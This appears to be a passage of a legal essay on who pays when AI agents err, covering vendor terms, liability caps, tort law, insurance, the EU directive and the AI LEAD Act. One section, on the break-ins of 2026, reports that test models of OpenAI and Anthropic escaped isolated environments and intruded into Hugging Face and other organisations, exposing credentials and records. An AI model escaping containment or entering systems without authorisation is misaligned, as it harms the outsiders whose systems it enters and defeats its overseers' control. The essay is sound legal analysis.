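Retailers have started writing terms about agents too. According to Machine Herald's *Target Rewrites Its Terms So Customers Eat the Cost* (2026), Target now treats a purchase by a customer's shopping agent as "authorized by you". If a ChatGPT user's agent bought the wrong thing there, OpenAI would send the user to his bank, and Target could tell the bank that he had authorised the payment.

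Both developers concede that some jurisdictions forbid such disclaimers and caps, and the British record collector's rights would survive them. Birhane (2026) and co-authors compared six generative AI services from the viewpoint of a consumer in the EU and still raised new concerns about responsibility, liability and users' rights. AI companies are not unusual in excluding indirect losses. ConductAtlas' *Exclusion of indirect and consequential damages*, a rough automated count that seems to cover online services in general, found such a clause on 292 of 352 platforms (83 per cent).

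### Terms for businesses

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of November 2026, business customers also get the service "as is". The terms cap liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, for negligence as well as breach of contract. The cap applies even if the customer's other remedies "fail of their essential purpose". UCITA would have made such a clause enforceable, and sellers include it even without UCITA.

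OpenAI's business agreement of May 2025 was slightly more generous. It warranted that the services would work in all material respects as documented, and it did not apply its liability cap of 12 months' fees to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A newer version took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas. Cohere, a smaller developer, also caps its liability at 12 months' fees, according to terms quoted by ConductAtlas.

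Google added terms on "Agentic AI Services" to its cloud contracts in April 2025, according to its change log. Its *Gemini Enterprise for Customer Experience- Essentials Additional Terms of Service*, last modified on April 15, 2026, govern a product that includes agents for businesses. They make the customer "solely responsible" for supervising the agents and for everything the agents do. The December 2025 terms for *Gemini Enterprise* contain a similar clause. The 2026 terms also require the customer to decide whether agents are "fit for your use case". Article 2's implied warranty of fitness makes the seller responsible for that decision when the buyer relies on the seller's advice.

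| Seller and customers | Date of text | Promise about quality | Cap on seller's liability | Indemnities | Who answers for the agent's actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals | January 1, 2026; agent clause November 13, 2026 | None | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | Organisations indemnify OpenAI | User |
| Anthropic, individuals | October 8, 2025 | None | 6 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | User indemnifies Anthropic | User |
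| OpenAI, businesses | May 2025; replaced January 2026 | Works materially as documented | 12 months' payments, with exceptions | OpenAI covers intellectual property claims; customer covers its content, its applications and misuse | Customer |
| Anthropic, businesses | Undated; in force November 2026 | None | 12 months' fees | Anthropic covers intellectual property claims; customer covers its inputs and prohibited uses | Customer |
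| Google, customer-service agents for businesses | April 15, 2026 | Left to Google's general terms | Left to Google's general terms | Left to Google's general terms | Customer |

The indemnities are the main exception to the caps. If someone sues a business customer for copyright infringement over the AI's output, Anthropic and OpenAI will generally defend the customer and pay the judgment without a cap, subject to conditions. OpenAI withdraws the protection from customers who ignored its filters or should have known that the output infringed. Copyright judgments can be very large, so these companies will accept a large and uncertain risk when it helps them sell. Neither offers anything comparable for an agent's mistakes.

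Customers get even less protection for features still in testing, and developers often release new agent products at that stage. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit liability for a beta service to 12 months' fees or $1,000, whichever is less. Google's cloud business limits it to the contract's usual cap or $25,000, whichever is less, so a small customer whose usual cap is below $25,000 gets only the usual cap. By contrast, Google warrants that its "Premium Software" will work materially as documented for a year, although if it doesn't, Google need only repair it, replace it or give a refund.

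### A $60,000 mistake

Suppose the plumbing wholesaler has paid $200 a month for a purchasing agent for a year, under a contract with a 12-month cap. The wholesaler tells the agent to buy 15 pipe fittings at $40 each, cut to one customer's measurements, but the agent orders 1,500. By the time anyone notices, the supplier has cut them all, and nobody else wants them. For simplicity, assume the whole $60,000 bill is a loss.

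Under the cap, the seller owes at most 12 × $200 = $2,400, or 4 per cent of the loss. If the wholesaler had subscribed only three months before the loss, the maximum would be $600. The seller may well owe nothing, because the wholesaler must still show that it broke a promise, and an "as is" contract contains very few. The seller will also argue that the cost of a bad order is a consequential loss, which the contract excludes.

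A mandatory warranty that only stopped the seller from disclaiming merchantability would not much change what the seller owes, because the seller could still cap damages at $2,400. If the law also overrode the cap and the exclusion, as British law does for consumers, the seller could owe the full $60,000. But the wholesaler would have to prove that the agent was below standard. An agent that gets one order in 50 wrong surely is, but one that gets one in 10,000 wrong may be as good as a reasonable buyer expects. The wholesaler would also recover less if it had ignored an email that gave it a day to cancel free of charge.

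The seller would add the cost of claims to the price. If one customer in 1,000 suffered a loss like this each year, the average cost would be $60 per customer, or $5 a month. If one in 50 did, the cost would be $100 a month and the subscription would rise to $300. Many small firms would probably accept an extra $5 a month but not an extra $100.

**With a duty to disclose known defects.** Under Section 3.05(b) of the ALI Principles, the result would depend on what the seller knew. Suppose its engineers had found that the agent misreads quantities on pages that price goods by the pack, as the supplier's page did. If the seller had told customers, the wholesaler could have checked those orders by hand. If the seller had been careless but hadn't known of the defect, it would again owe at most $2,400.

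If the seller had known and kept quiet, the wholesaler might recover $2,400 or $60,000, depending on whether the cap still applied. State law could settle that. California law governs Anthropic's business contracts with American customers, and it doesn't let anyone use a contract to escape responsibility for their own fraud or wilful injury. In 2025 the California Supreme Court held that this rule also invalidates clauses that only limit damages for a wilful wrong. A buyer who proved deliberate concealment would therefore have a good chance of recovering the full loss, though in arbitration, which Anthropic's terms require.

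| Rule | Most the seller owes | Least the wholesaler bears |
|---|---|---|
| Standard terms, 12-month cap | $2,400 | $57,600 |
| Standard terms, Anthropic's cap for beta services | $1,000 | $59,000 |
| Mandatory warranty, cap still valid | $2,400 | $57,600 |
| Mandatory warranty, cap and exclusion void, agent below standard | $60,000 | $0 |
| Disclosure duty, seller did not know or gave a warning | $2,400 | $57,600 |
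| Disclosure duty, seller knew and kept quiet, cap void | $60,000 | $0 |

Developers' terms warn that agents make mistakes, and developers might say this already discloses the problem, but such a general warning would probably be too vague for the ALI's test. The harder problem is that an agent may have no particular defect. If it gets a quantity wrong in one order out of 200, for no reason anyone can identify, there is no bug to describe. But a seller that has measured the error rate knows something important that its customers don't, and could tell them in one sentence.

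### The sellers' reasons

OpenAI attributes inaccurate output to "the probabilistic nature of machine learning". The same request can produce different answers, and nobody can test every request in advance. This is a good reason not to promise that an agent will never make a mistake, but a weaker reason to promise nothing, because a company can still promise average performance. Cloud providers, for example, routinely promise that a service will be available 99.9 per cent of the time.

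Developers also can't see everything their customers do. The seller of a $200 subscription doesn't know whether the agent will order stationery or turbine parts, and the customer decides how much the agent can spend. Privacy promises further limit what developers can learn. Anthropic, for example, agrees not to train models on its business customers' content. But developers can still see some of what customers do. For models it designates as "Covered Models", Anthropic may keep customers' inputs and outputs and review them for safety, even if it had promised a customer not to retain them.

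The best argument for a cap on liability is that one fault can harm many customers at once. Suppose a software firm runs purchasing agents for 500 businesses and pays the developer $40 a month per business, or $240,000 a year in total. An update to the model makes the agents misread pack sizes, and 100 of the businesses lose $60,000 each. The losses total $6 million, 25 times what the firm pays the developer in a year, and the developer may have thousands of such customers. Anthropic tells individual users that it would not offer its services on these terms without the limits, which is believable for a cheap subscription.

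The usual reply, that the developer is best placed to reduce the risk, is right about errors in reading a web page. The developer can retrain the model or require confirmation of unusual quantities, which the wholesaler cannot do, and one fix protects every customer. But the wholesaler could have prevented most of the loss with a spending limit, if the seller offered one. A sensible rule would depend on who could have prevented the mistake more cheaply, but the standard terms leave nearly all of the loss with the customer in either case.

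Fear of ruin justifies some cap on liability, but it doesn't explain why the cap should depend on the subscription price, since a fixed sum per customer would also protect the developer. Developers can fairly answer that they have other reasons to fix mistakes, because customers notice wrong orders much more readily than disclaimers and can move to a competitor. This argument is stronger for frequent small errors than for rare expensive ones, which most customers never experience.

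The clauses on supervision also conflict with the reason for buying an agent. If the wholesaler places 200 orders a month and a clerk spends three minutes checking each, the checking takes ten hours. At $30 an hour, that costs $300, more than the subscription. Few customers will check every order, and when something goes wrong the seller can point out that they had agreed to do so.

### What larger customers negotiate

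A customer that spends enough can ask for different terms, usually service levels, higher liability caps, and duties to control and log what the agent does. Anthropic's contract allows changes if both sides sign them.

Service levels are the easiest to get, but they usually measure whether the system is running, and an agent that orders 1,500 fittings by mistake is still running. The customer needs a measure of correctness, such as a promise that 99.5 per cent of orders will match the instruction. Even then, the remedy is normally a credit against future fees, and a 10 per cent credit would give the wholesaler $20.

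A cap of five times the annual fees would be worth more to the wholesaler, up to $12,000. For some services that run on other companies' infrastructure, Google sets the limit at 12 months' fees or $25,000, whichever is greater, and the $25,000 minimum helps small customers most. A company that pays $5,000 a month already has a cap of $60,000, so the size of the cap should matter less to its lawyers than the exclusion of indirect losses. They might ask for a sentence saying that the cost of a mistaken transaction counts as direct damage.

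The published contracts contain the kinds of exceptions lawyers negotiate. For example, OpenAI's 2025 agreement let a customer claim indirect losses if OpenAI failed to follow its security measures, though the 12-month cap still applied to the total.

Controls may be the best thing to negotiate, because they can prevent the loss, which is much better for the wholesaler than claiming damages. If the agent cannot spend more than $500 without a clerk's approval, a single wrong order costs at most $500. Without logs of the agent's instructions and actions, the wholesaler would struggle to prove that it had asked for 15 fittings. Careful customers also ask for notice before the seller changes the underlying model, since an agent that passed its tests in March may behave differently in June. A small firm can't negotiate these things, but it can choose a product that includes them.

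### What insurers cover

The wholesaler's ordinary business insurance would probably not pay. General liability policies cover other people's claims for injury, property damage and some harms from advertising, not a firm's own loss from a bad purchase.

Insurers have also begun to exclude AI from policies that might otherwise apply. Verisk, which writes standard forms for much of the American insurance industry, introduced exclusions for generative AI that insurers can add to general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies covering company directors and professional errors. AIG and Great American also sought regulators' permission to use AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Two firms with the same agent may therefore have quite different cover.

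Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has backed AI sellers' performance guarantees since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian firm, began offering a policy through insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025. The policy pays for some losses when an AI system performs worse than the insurer expected. If the purchasing agent had always got one order in 200 wrong, the policy might not cover the mistake with the fittings, because the agent was performing as usual.

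This market weakens the claim that sellers can't take on more risk, since a seller could promise a certain error rate and insure the promise. Insurers, like developers, worry that one fault could cause thousands of claims, so the limits on such policies are likely to be modest. In Britain, a seller's insurance can also be a reason not to enforce its liability cap, as in *St Albans*. But Anthropic's business terms place British customers under Irish law, which would usually keep the 1977 act from applying.

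### Refusing to enforce the terms

A more drastic proposal is that courts should not enforce these standard terms until governments regulate AI products. The argument is that disclaimers are tolerable when a regulator sets a minimum standard, as with medicines or aircraft. Without one, contract liability is one of the few outside pressures on quality, and the terms remove most of that liability. Small buyers gain little by shopping around because the leading sellers' terms are so similar. The rule would also give developers a reason to support regulation, because regulation would make their disclaimers enforceable again.

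American judges have refused to enforce terms that limit liability before. In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), New Jersey's highest court refused to enforce a disclaimer that nearly all American carmakers used, six years before Congress passed a general law on car safety. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), the California Supreme Court struck down a hospital's waiver of liability for negligence. One factor it listed was whether the business was of a kind "generally thought suitable for public regulation". AI fits that description quite well.

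But *Henningsen* concerned a woman injured in a crash and *Tunkl* a hospital patient. A wholesaler that loses money on pipe fittings has a much weaker case, because Article 2's drafters did not intend unconscionability to shift ordinary commercial risks. It would also be hard to say when the rule ends. For example, a state law requiring chatbots to identify themselves regulates AI but does not address whether an agent can read a quantity. And if developers faced unlimited claims on a $200 subscription, some would stop selling it to small businesses, the customers the rule is meant to help.

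A narrower version would be easier to defend. Courts could refuse to enforce a cap when the seller had concealed a known fault, as California law nearly does already, and leave other commercial losses to the contract. The wholesaler would then recover its $60,000 only if it could find out what the engineers knew.

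## Harm to people who signed no contract

When the plumbing wholesaler's purchasing agent orders the wrong fittings, the seller's standard terms largely decide who pays. Suppose the same agent, looking for a substitute valve, sends a small manufacturer's website so many requests that it goes down for a day. The manufacturer loses $30,000 in sales, pays a technician $4,000 to rebuild order records that the crash corrupted, and pays $6,000 to repair a cutting machine that ran off the same server and broke when the server stopped. The seller's terms do not bind the manufacturer, which never accepted a disclaimer or a liability cap. It can therefore sue for the full $40,000, but it will probably recover much less.

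### Why warranty law stops near the buyer

Article 2 gives people outside the contract only limited rights under a seller's warranties. The UCC offers the states three versions of the rule. The most widely adopted covers the buyer's household and guests, and only if they are physically injured. The broadest covers anyone whom the seller could reasonably expect the goods to affect, which might include the manufacturer. But an outsider gets no better warranty than the buyer had, and according to the drafters' comments, a seller can use its disclaimer against outsiders too. If the wholesaler took the agent "as is", outsiders have no warranty to rely on either.

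A disclaimer is no defence to the manufacturer's tort claim, because a contract between two businesses cannot waive a third's right to sue them for damage. The two businesses can agree which of them will pay, and sellers' terms make customers cover some outsiders' claims.

Peter Alces, a law professor, predicted in *W(h)ither Warranty* (1999) that cases about badly designed software would move from warranty law to product liability in tort. Something similar had already happened with cars and tools. In *Henningsen*, a New Jersey court extended a car's warranty to cover the buyer's injured wife. Three years later the California Supreme Court dropped the contract reasoning and held a manufacturer strictly liable in tort to a man hurt by a power tool his wife had given him.

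Alces was largely right about injuries. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, are suing OpenAI over the design of ChatGPT, and their claims include strict liability and negligence, according to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*. A woman stalked by a ChatGPT user has sued OpenAI for negligence, defective design and failure to warn. She alleges that the company called her report about him "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. Neither article mentions a warranty claim. For businesses that have only lost money, the move Alces predicted has mostly not happened, because product liability rarely covers such losses.

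### Carelessness by the user, the deployer or the developer

The ordinary tort claim is negligence. The manufacturer must prove that someone failed to take reasonable care, that this caused the outage, and that a sensible person would have foreseen that kind of harm.

The wholesaler is the user, and it may not have been careless. It bought a well-known service and asked for a valve. The manufacturer's claim against it would be stronger if the wholesaler had left the agent running overnight after it crashed another supplier's site. The wholesaler also promised the seller that it would supervise the agent. The manufacturer can't enforce that promise, but its lawyer could use it as evidence that the wholesaler knew agents need watching.

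The wholesaler would be worse off if a clerk had done the same thing, because employers are liable for their employees' carelessness at work, however well they trained and supervised them. With a program, the manufacturer has to show that a person or company was careless. Schneier (2026), a security expert, argues in *AI and Liability* that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. He calls letting companies blame faulty AI a "massive handout" because it would give them a reason to replace people whose mistakes they must pay for.

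The deployer, which runs the purchasing service, is the most promising defendant because it controls how the agent behaves on other people's websites. American judges often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Suppose the agents of a deployer's 500 customers crash ten small websites a year, at an average cost of $40,000 per crash. A limit on how fast the agents send requests would cost $10,000 a year and prevent eight of the crashes, saving $320,000. By that comparison, a deployer without the limit was careless. It might still argue that a competent manufacturer would have protected its site against bursts of traffic, and in most states that argument, if it succeeded, would reduce the damages.

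The developer is harder to hold liable. It may have trained a model that ignores signs that a website is failing, but it will argue that it sells a general model and that the deployer chose the settings. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that the remaining gaps in liability matter most for model developers.

A California statute, AB 316, bars defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. Defendants may still argue that they took reasonable care or could not have foreseen the harm.

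Causation can defeat an otherwise good claim. Suppose careful testing would have cut the chance of a crash from 10 per cent to 6. Careless testing then accounts for four crashes in ten, so it probably did not cause the manufacturer's crash. Courts usually require proof that carelessness more likely than not caused the loss, so the manufacturer gets nothing from the developer. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, sees a close parallel in medical malpractice, where a treatment's effect on a patient's recovery can be just as uncertain, and would borrow the solutions courts have found there. Some American states, for example, let patients recover damages in proportion to the chance they lost. That rule would give the manufacturer 40 per cent of its recoverable damages.

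### Lost sales

Even if the manufacturer proves carelessness, it may not recover the $30,000. The economic loss rule confines a disappointed buyer to its contract. Under a similar rule, strangers usually can't recover for carelessness that cost them money but didn't injure them or damage their property. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes in 2015, local businesses sued the gas company for lost trade. The California Supreme Court rejected those claims in 2019, partly because one accident can cost an almost unlimited number of businesses money. A minority of courts allow some such claims. In 1985 New Jersey's highest court let an airline sue for business it lost when a chemical leak at a nearby rail yard forced it to evacuate.

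The broken cutting machine is property, so the manufacturer can recover the $6,000. It is less clear whether the corrupted records are property. In disputes over insurance policies, a federal judge in Arizona decided in 2000 that lost data counted as physical damage, while a federal appeals court in Virginia held in 2003 that data and software were not tangible property. If a court treats the records as property, the manufacturer can claim the $4,000 and perhaps the sales it lost because the records were unusable. Its damages could therefore range from $6,000 to $40,000.

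The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking statute, lets victims who have no contract with the defendant recover the cost of responding to a break-in and revenue lost while a service was down. But they must show that the defendant acted knowingly or intentionally, which is difficult when an agent overloads a public website by accident. The act also bars suits for negligent software design.

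### Whether an AI agent is a product

Under product liability, an injured person does not always have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and bystanders can sue as well as buyers. But the law developed mainly around physical goods. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled on a claim by readers who had fallen seriously ill after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms. It held that the guide was not a product, because their complaint was about its ideas. The judges added that software which fails to do what its designers intended might be different. An agent that overloads a server looks more like a faulty machine than like the mushroom guide, which is the closer comparison for an agent that gives bad advice.

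The leading recent decision makes a similar distinction. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a chatbot company, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida ruled that the app was a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the chats. The ruling was preliminary, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed it.

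This dispute does not arise when the software is part of a physical product. In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a crash in which a car using its Autopilot system killed one bystander and injured another after the driver looked away to find his phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. The victims had signed no contract, and the driver's carelessness did not release Tesla from liability.

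American law holds a maker liable for a manufacturing defect, such as a cracked bolt in one car, no matter how careful the maker was. For a design defect, most states ask whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer design, which is close to asking whether it was negligent. A model that learned its behaviour from data doesn't clearly fit either category. Herbosch argues for treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make the developer liable without proof of negligence. The analogy is imperfect because a cracked bolt departs from the maker's design, whereas the model may be exactly what its training process was bound to produce.

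None of this would let the manufacturer recover its lost sales, because product liability covers injuries and damage to other property. It also applies only to products that someone has sold or supplied.

### When careful conduct is not enough

In the example, a limit on requests prevented eight of the ten crashes. Suppose the only way to stop the other two, which cost $80,000, is to pay people to watch every session, at $300,000 a year. A reasonable deployer would not pay for this and would not be negligent, so the owners of the two websites would bear the $80,000 even though everyone had behaved sensibly.

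In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. Strict liability would make the deployer pay whether or not it had been careless. The deployer still wouldn't hire the watchers, but it would have to pay the $80,000, or $160 a year for each customer. It would also have a reason to look for cheaper precautions that no court would have thought to require.

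American courts already impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. The activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. An AI purchasing agent meets neither condition, because it mostly puts other people's income and data at risk, and businesses everywhere use such software.

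Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, who work on technology and law at Harvard, would vary the rules for AI systems according to risk. Farrar (2026) explains in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* that they borrow from medieval English law on animals and ask how dangerous a system is and whether anyone can be held accountable for it. They compare a city's faulty chatbot to a pet whose owner must put things right, and a system that sorts emergency patients to a dangerous dog, which needs closer regulation but still has an owner. Their "wolves" are high-risk systems that nobody controls.

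Herbosch thinks existing law fits most AI systems. The hard cases are very complex systems and those that mainly benefit people other than their operators, for which Herbosch would adjust the law rather than create a separate regime. This is persuasive for the crashed website, where the deployer's failure to set a limit was ordinary carelessness. But the argument rests on the assumption that systems perform specific tasks. It is less secure for agents that work for days and choose their own methods, because it is harder to say in advance what reasonable care requires.

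### The break-ins of 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had left an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI calls this the most severe case of its kind that it has found and attributes the intrusion mainly to an internal research model and to models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

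*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) also lists the RubyGems software repository, the German site DseWiki, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites as affected. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. California says some of the agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses.

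Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. The most serious case exposed credentials and a database with several hundred rows of live data. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that Anthropic notified all three organisations on July 27. It had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that ran the test environments. It said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is not an admission of legal liability.

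Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, reported on August 3 that nobody was quite sure of the answer. These cases are simpler than the wholesaler's in one way, because the developer was running the agents itself, with no deployer or user in between and no contract capping the claim. But that also makes product liability a poor fit, since OpenAI mainly blames an internal model that it had never sold to anyone.

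Negligence fits better. Anthropic wrote that checking every internet connection before the tests and monitoring the logs as they ran would have helped it find the problem sooner. A claimant's lawyer would argue that reasonable care required both steps. OpenAI, by its own account, learned of the Hugging Face intrusion only when Hugging Face told it days later. Both companies could say that nobody had expected models to behave like this, but Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, found that expert assessments and test results had already suggested that leading models could carry out such an attack. No developer can make that argument about incidents after July.

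These facts also bear on Hawthorne's worry. If better monitoring would have caught the problem, more care was still possible, and negligence law can deal with it. But OpenAI has told California's attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. The company could have been careless that often, or its precautions may not work well enough. The incidents also don't fit the Harvard scheme well. Farrar presents Hugging Face as one version of the "wolves", but the agents had an obvious owner with plenty of money.

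Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, the best-known victim, said in July that he was not suing OpenAI and wanted $100 million worth of computing power instead, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). He also asked OpenAI to release complete records of what the models had done. A well-known company can bargain like this because the publicity helps it, but the manufacturer with the crashed website doesn't have that leverage.

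Two outsiders have sued OpenAI. On September 29 a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), asked a San Francisco court to bar the company and its agents from entering computer systems without authorisation. LASST alleges that about 700 agents took part in the intrusion. According to ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), it also alleges that they stole credentials and reached parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

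LASST relies on California's anti-hacking statute, which punishes people who act knowingly. OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing, so the case may depend on whether a court attributes the agents' conduct to the company. LASST argues that OpenAI is "responsible for the conduct of its agents" and cites AB 316, but that law only removes a defence and doesn't establish the knowledge that the anti-hacking statute requires.

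California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. The state alleges that OpenAI tested advanced models without the safeguards needed to contain them, and that this was a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's rights. It also alleges that the company misled people about its testing. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out over a problem every major developer faces.

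Neither suit seeks damages for the organisations whose systems the agents entered. LASST sued under the state's unfair competition law, which allows private claimants to obtain court orders and restitution but not damages. The state is seeking an injunction, the company's gains from the alleged wrongdoing and fines of $2,500 per violation. No suit against Anthropic over its three incidents is known. Unless they have settled privately, the victims have so far borne their own losses.

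### Statements that a company's AI makes about outsiders

In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries it shows above search results. Google argued that users can check the answers and know not to trust AI blindly. According to Schneier, the court rejected both points and described the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities". On that reasoning, a company is liable for what its AI says as it is for its own statements, and a court doesn't have to decide whether the AI is a product. A Hamburg court had taken a similar approach in September 2025, when it ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim about a campaign group.

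Schneier warns that the ruling, if it stands, could be devastating for this feature. He calculates that an error rate of 10 per cent on five trillion searches a year means about 16,000 wrong summaries a second. That overstates the problem, because not every search produces a summary and most errors harm nobody. But the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario because a summary falsely identified him as a sex offender.

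An American court reached nearly the opposite result in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling money. The Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT's warnings about errors meant that a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact, and partly because the journalist had not believed it. Walters never agreed to those warnings, but they still counted against him, because defamation depends on what the reader understands. This reasoning shouldn't carry over to damage that an agent does, because a warning on the wholesaler's screen doesn't protect the manufacturer's server.

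### The EU's new product liability directive

The European Union has settled by legislation whether software is a product, a question American judges are deciding case by case. Directive 2024/2853, which replaces a product liability law from 1985, defines software as a product, including AI systems, whether customers install them or use them online. It exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

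Suppose a neighbour in Lyon uses an AI agent to tidy an online folder that he shares with the record collector, and the agent deletes the collector's catalogue and family photographs. Recovering them costs €900. The collector can claim compensation even though he has no contract with the agent's seller. The firm that sells the agent under its own name counts as its manufacturer, and the developer of the underlying model is liable too if the model was the defective part. If that developer is based outside the EU, the collector can pursue its importer or its representative in the EU. No contract term can limit the liability of any of these firms to him.

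The collector must prove that the agent was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused his loss. He could hardly do that without the company's records, so the directive helps him. Once his claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the agent was defective. It also presumes a defect if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once he has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.

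The most important presumption for AI applies when technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the case. The claimant then has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless the country has abolished that defence. Developers will probably rely on this defence when an agent does something nobody predicted. But a company that still controls its software through updates generally can't escape liability by showing that the fault appeared after the sale.

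The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and destroyed data. It excludes property used only for work and data used professionally. Only individuals can claim, so neither the valve manufacturer nor Hugging Face could. It also doesn't cover models that a company only tests internally, because a manufacturer that never put a product on the market is exempt.

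A business victim therefore depends on each country's general law of fault, and the Commission has abandoned a separate proposal to make fault by AI companies easier to prove. German law restricts claims for purely financial loss much as American law does. French law has no such general rule, so a manufacturer in Lyon could claim its €30,000 of lost sales if it proved fault.

The new rules apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for countries to enact them. Products sold by then stay under the old law, but one that is substantially modified afterward counts as new. An agent first sold in June 2026 could therefore come under the directive after a major update in 2027.

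The German government approved its bill in December 2025, nearly a year before the deadline, but some of the 27 countries are likely to be late. France enacted the 1985 directive almost ten years late. Delay leaves claimants worse off because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. National judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but if that law covers only physical goods, the collector may have to wait for his parliament to act.

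## Liability proposals of 2025 and 2026 compared with the earlier attempts

If the software proposals are any guide to AI agents, they should yield testable predictions. UCITA and the revised Article 2 were meant for every kind of buyer and failed, while Britain and the EU enacted rules for consumers only. UETA, which settles whose order it is when a program places one but not whether the program works, passed in 49 states. Film studios and newspapers negotiated exemptions from UCITA. Microsoft and the Linux Foundation jointly opposed the ALI's duty to disclose known hidden defects. Because no statute replaced Article 2, judges continued to decide software disputes case by case.

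| Prediction for AI agents | What would refute it | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Broad rules on quality stall, while narrow consumer rules pass | A legislature enacts general quality rules that protect business buyers, or narrow consumer bills fail just as often | Supported |
| Rules on who is bound pass before rules on quality | Quality rules for agents take effect while the law on who answers for an agent is still unwritten | Supported in the United States, contradicted in Europe |
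| Organised industries win carve-outs | An industry campaigns for an exemption from a liability law and the law passes without it | Undecided |
| A duty to disclose known defects unites open and proprietary developers against it | Leading developers split over such a duty, or support it | Undecided |
| Pressure moves to courts, regulators and insurers | Lawsuits and enforcement dry up, or legislatures settle the question first | Supported |

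### The 2023 plan for software in general

In its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023, the Biden administration called for a law that would stop software makers "with market power" from "fully disclaiming liability by contract" and set a higher standard of care for high-risk uses. Companies that followed secure development practices would have had a safe harbour from some claims. The administration also said that the open-source developer of a component should not be held responsible, which answered one of the objections of 2009.

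The plan would have done little for the plumbing wholesaler. The wholesaler's $6,000 stock program probably came from a small publisher without market power, and dropping orders is not a security failure. Limiting the rule to powerful sellers was also odd, because Marotta-Wurgler found that sellers with a large market share offer much the same terms as small ones.

The Biden administration's liability proposal never became a bill, so software companies never had to organise against it. The administration's implementation plan called for a legal symposium and made a liability framework a long-term goal. In 2024 the federal cybersecurity agency invited companies to sign a voluntary pledge to build safer products. The administration left office in January 2025, and that June President Trump cancelled parts of a Biden order that would have made federal software suppliers submit proof of secure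 development.

### The AI LEAD Act

The closest thing to a general code on the quality of AI systems is the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill that Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced on September 29, 2025. It would make developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express warranty, and systems in an unreasonably dangerous condition. A developer would be liable for a dangerous defect even if it had taken every possible care, and even to people who had no contract with it. The bill has no implied warranty of merchantability, so a developer that promises nothing has no warranty to break, though the bill's duty of care would fill part of that gap.

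The bill is boldest in its treatment of contracts. It would bar developers from using them to waive a customer's rights, rule out a court or procedure, or "unreasonably" limit their own liability for the harms the bill covers, and it would make any such term unenforceable.

The purchasing agent that ordered 1,500 pipe fittings instead of 15 cost the wholesaler $60,000, and the contract capped the seller's liability at $2,400. A judge could well find a cap at 4 per cent of the loss unreasonable. But the bill doesn't define a reasonable cap, and sellers would presumably try $10,000 next. The wholesaler would still have to prove carelessness, a broken promise or a dangerous defect. The economic loss rule should not bar the claim, since the bill's definition of harm includes "financial or reputational injury".

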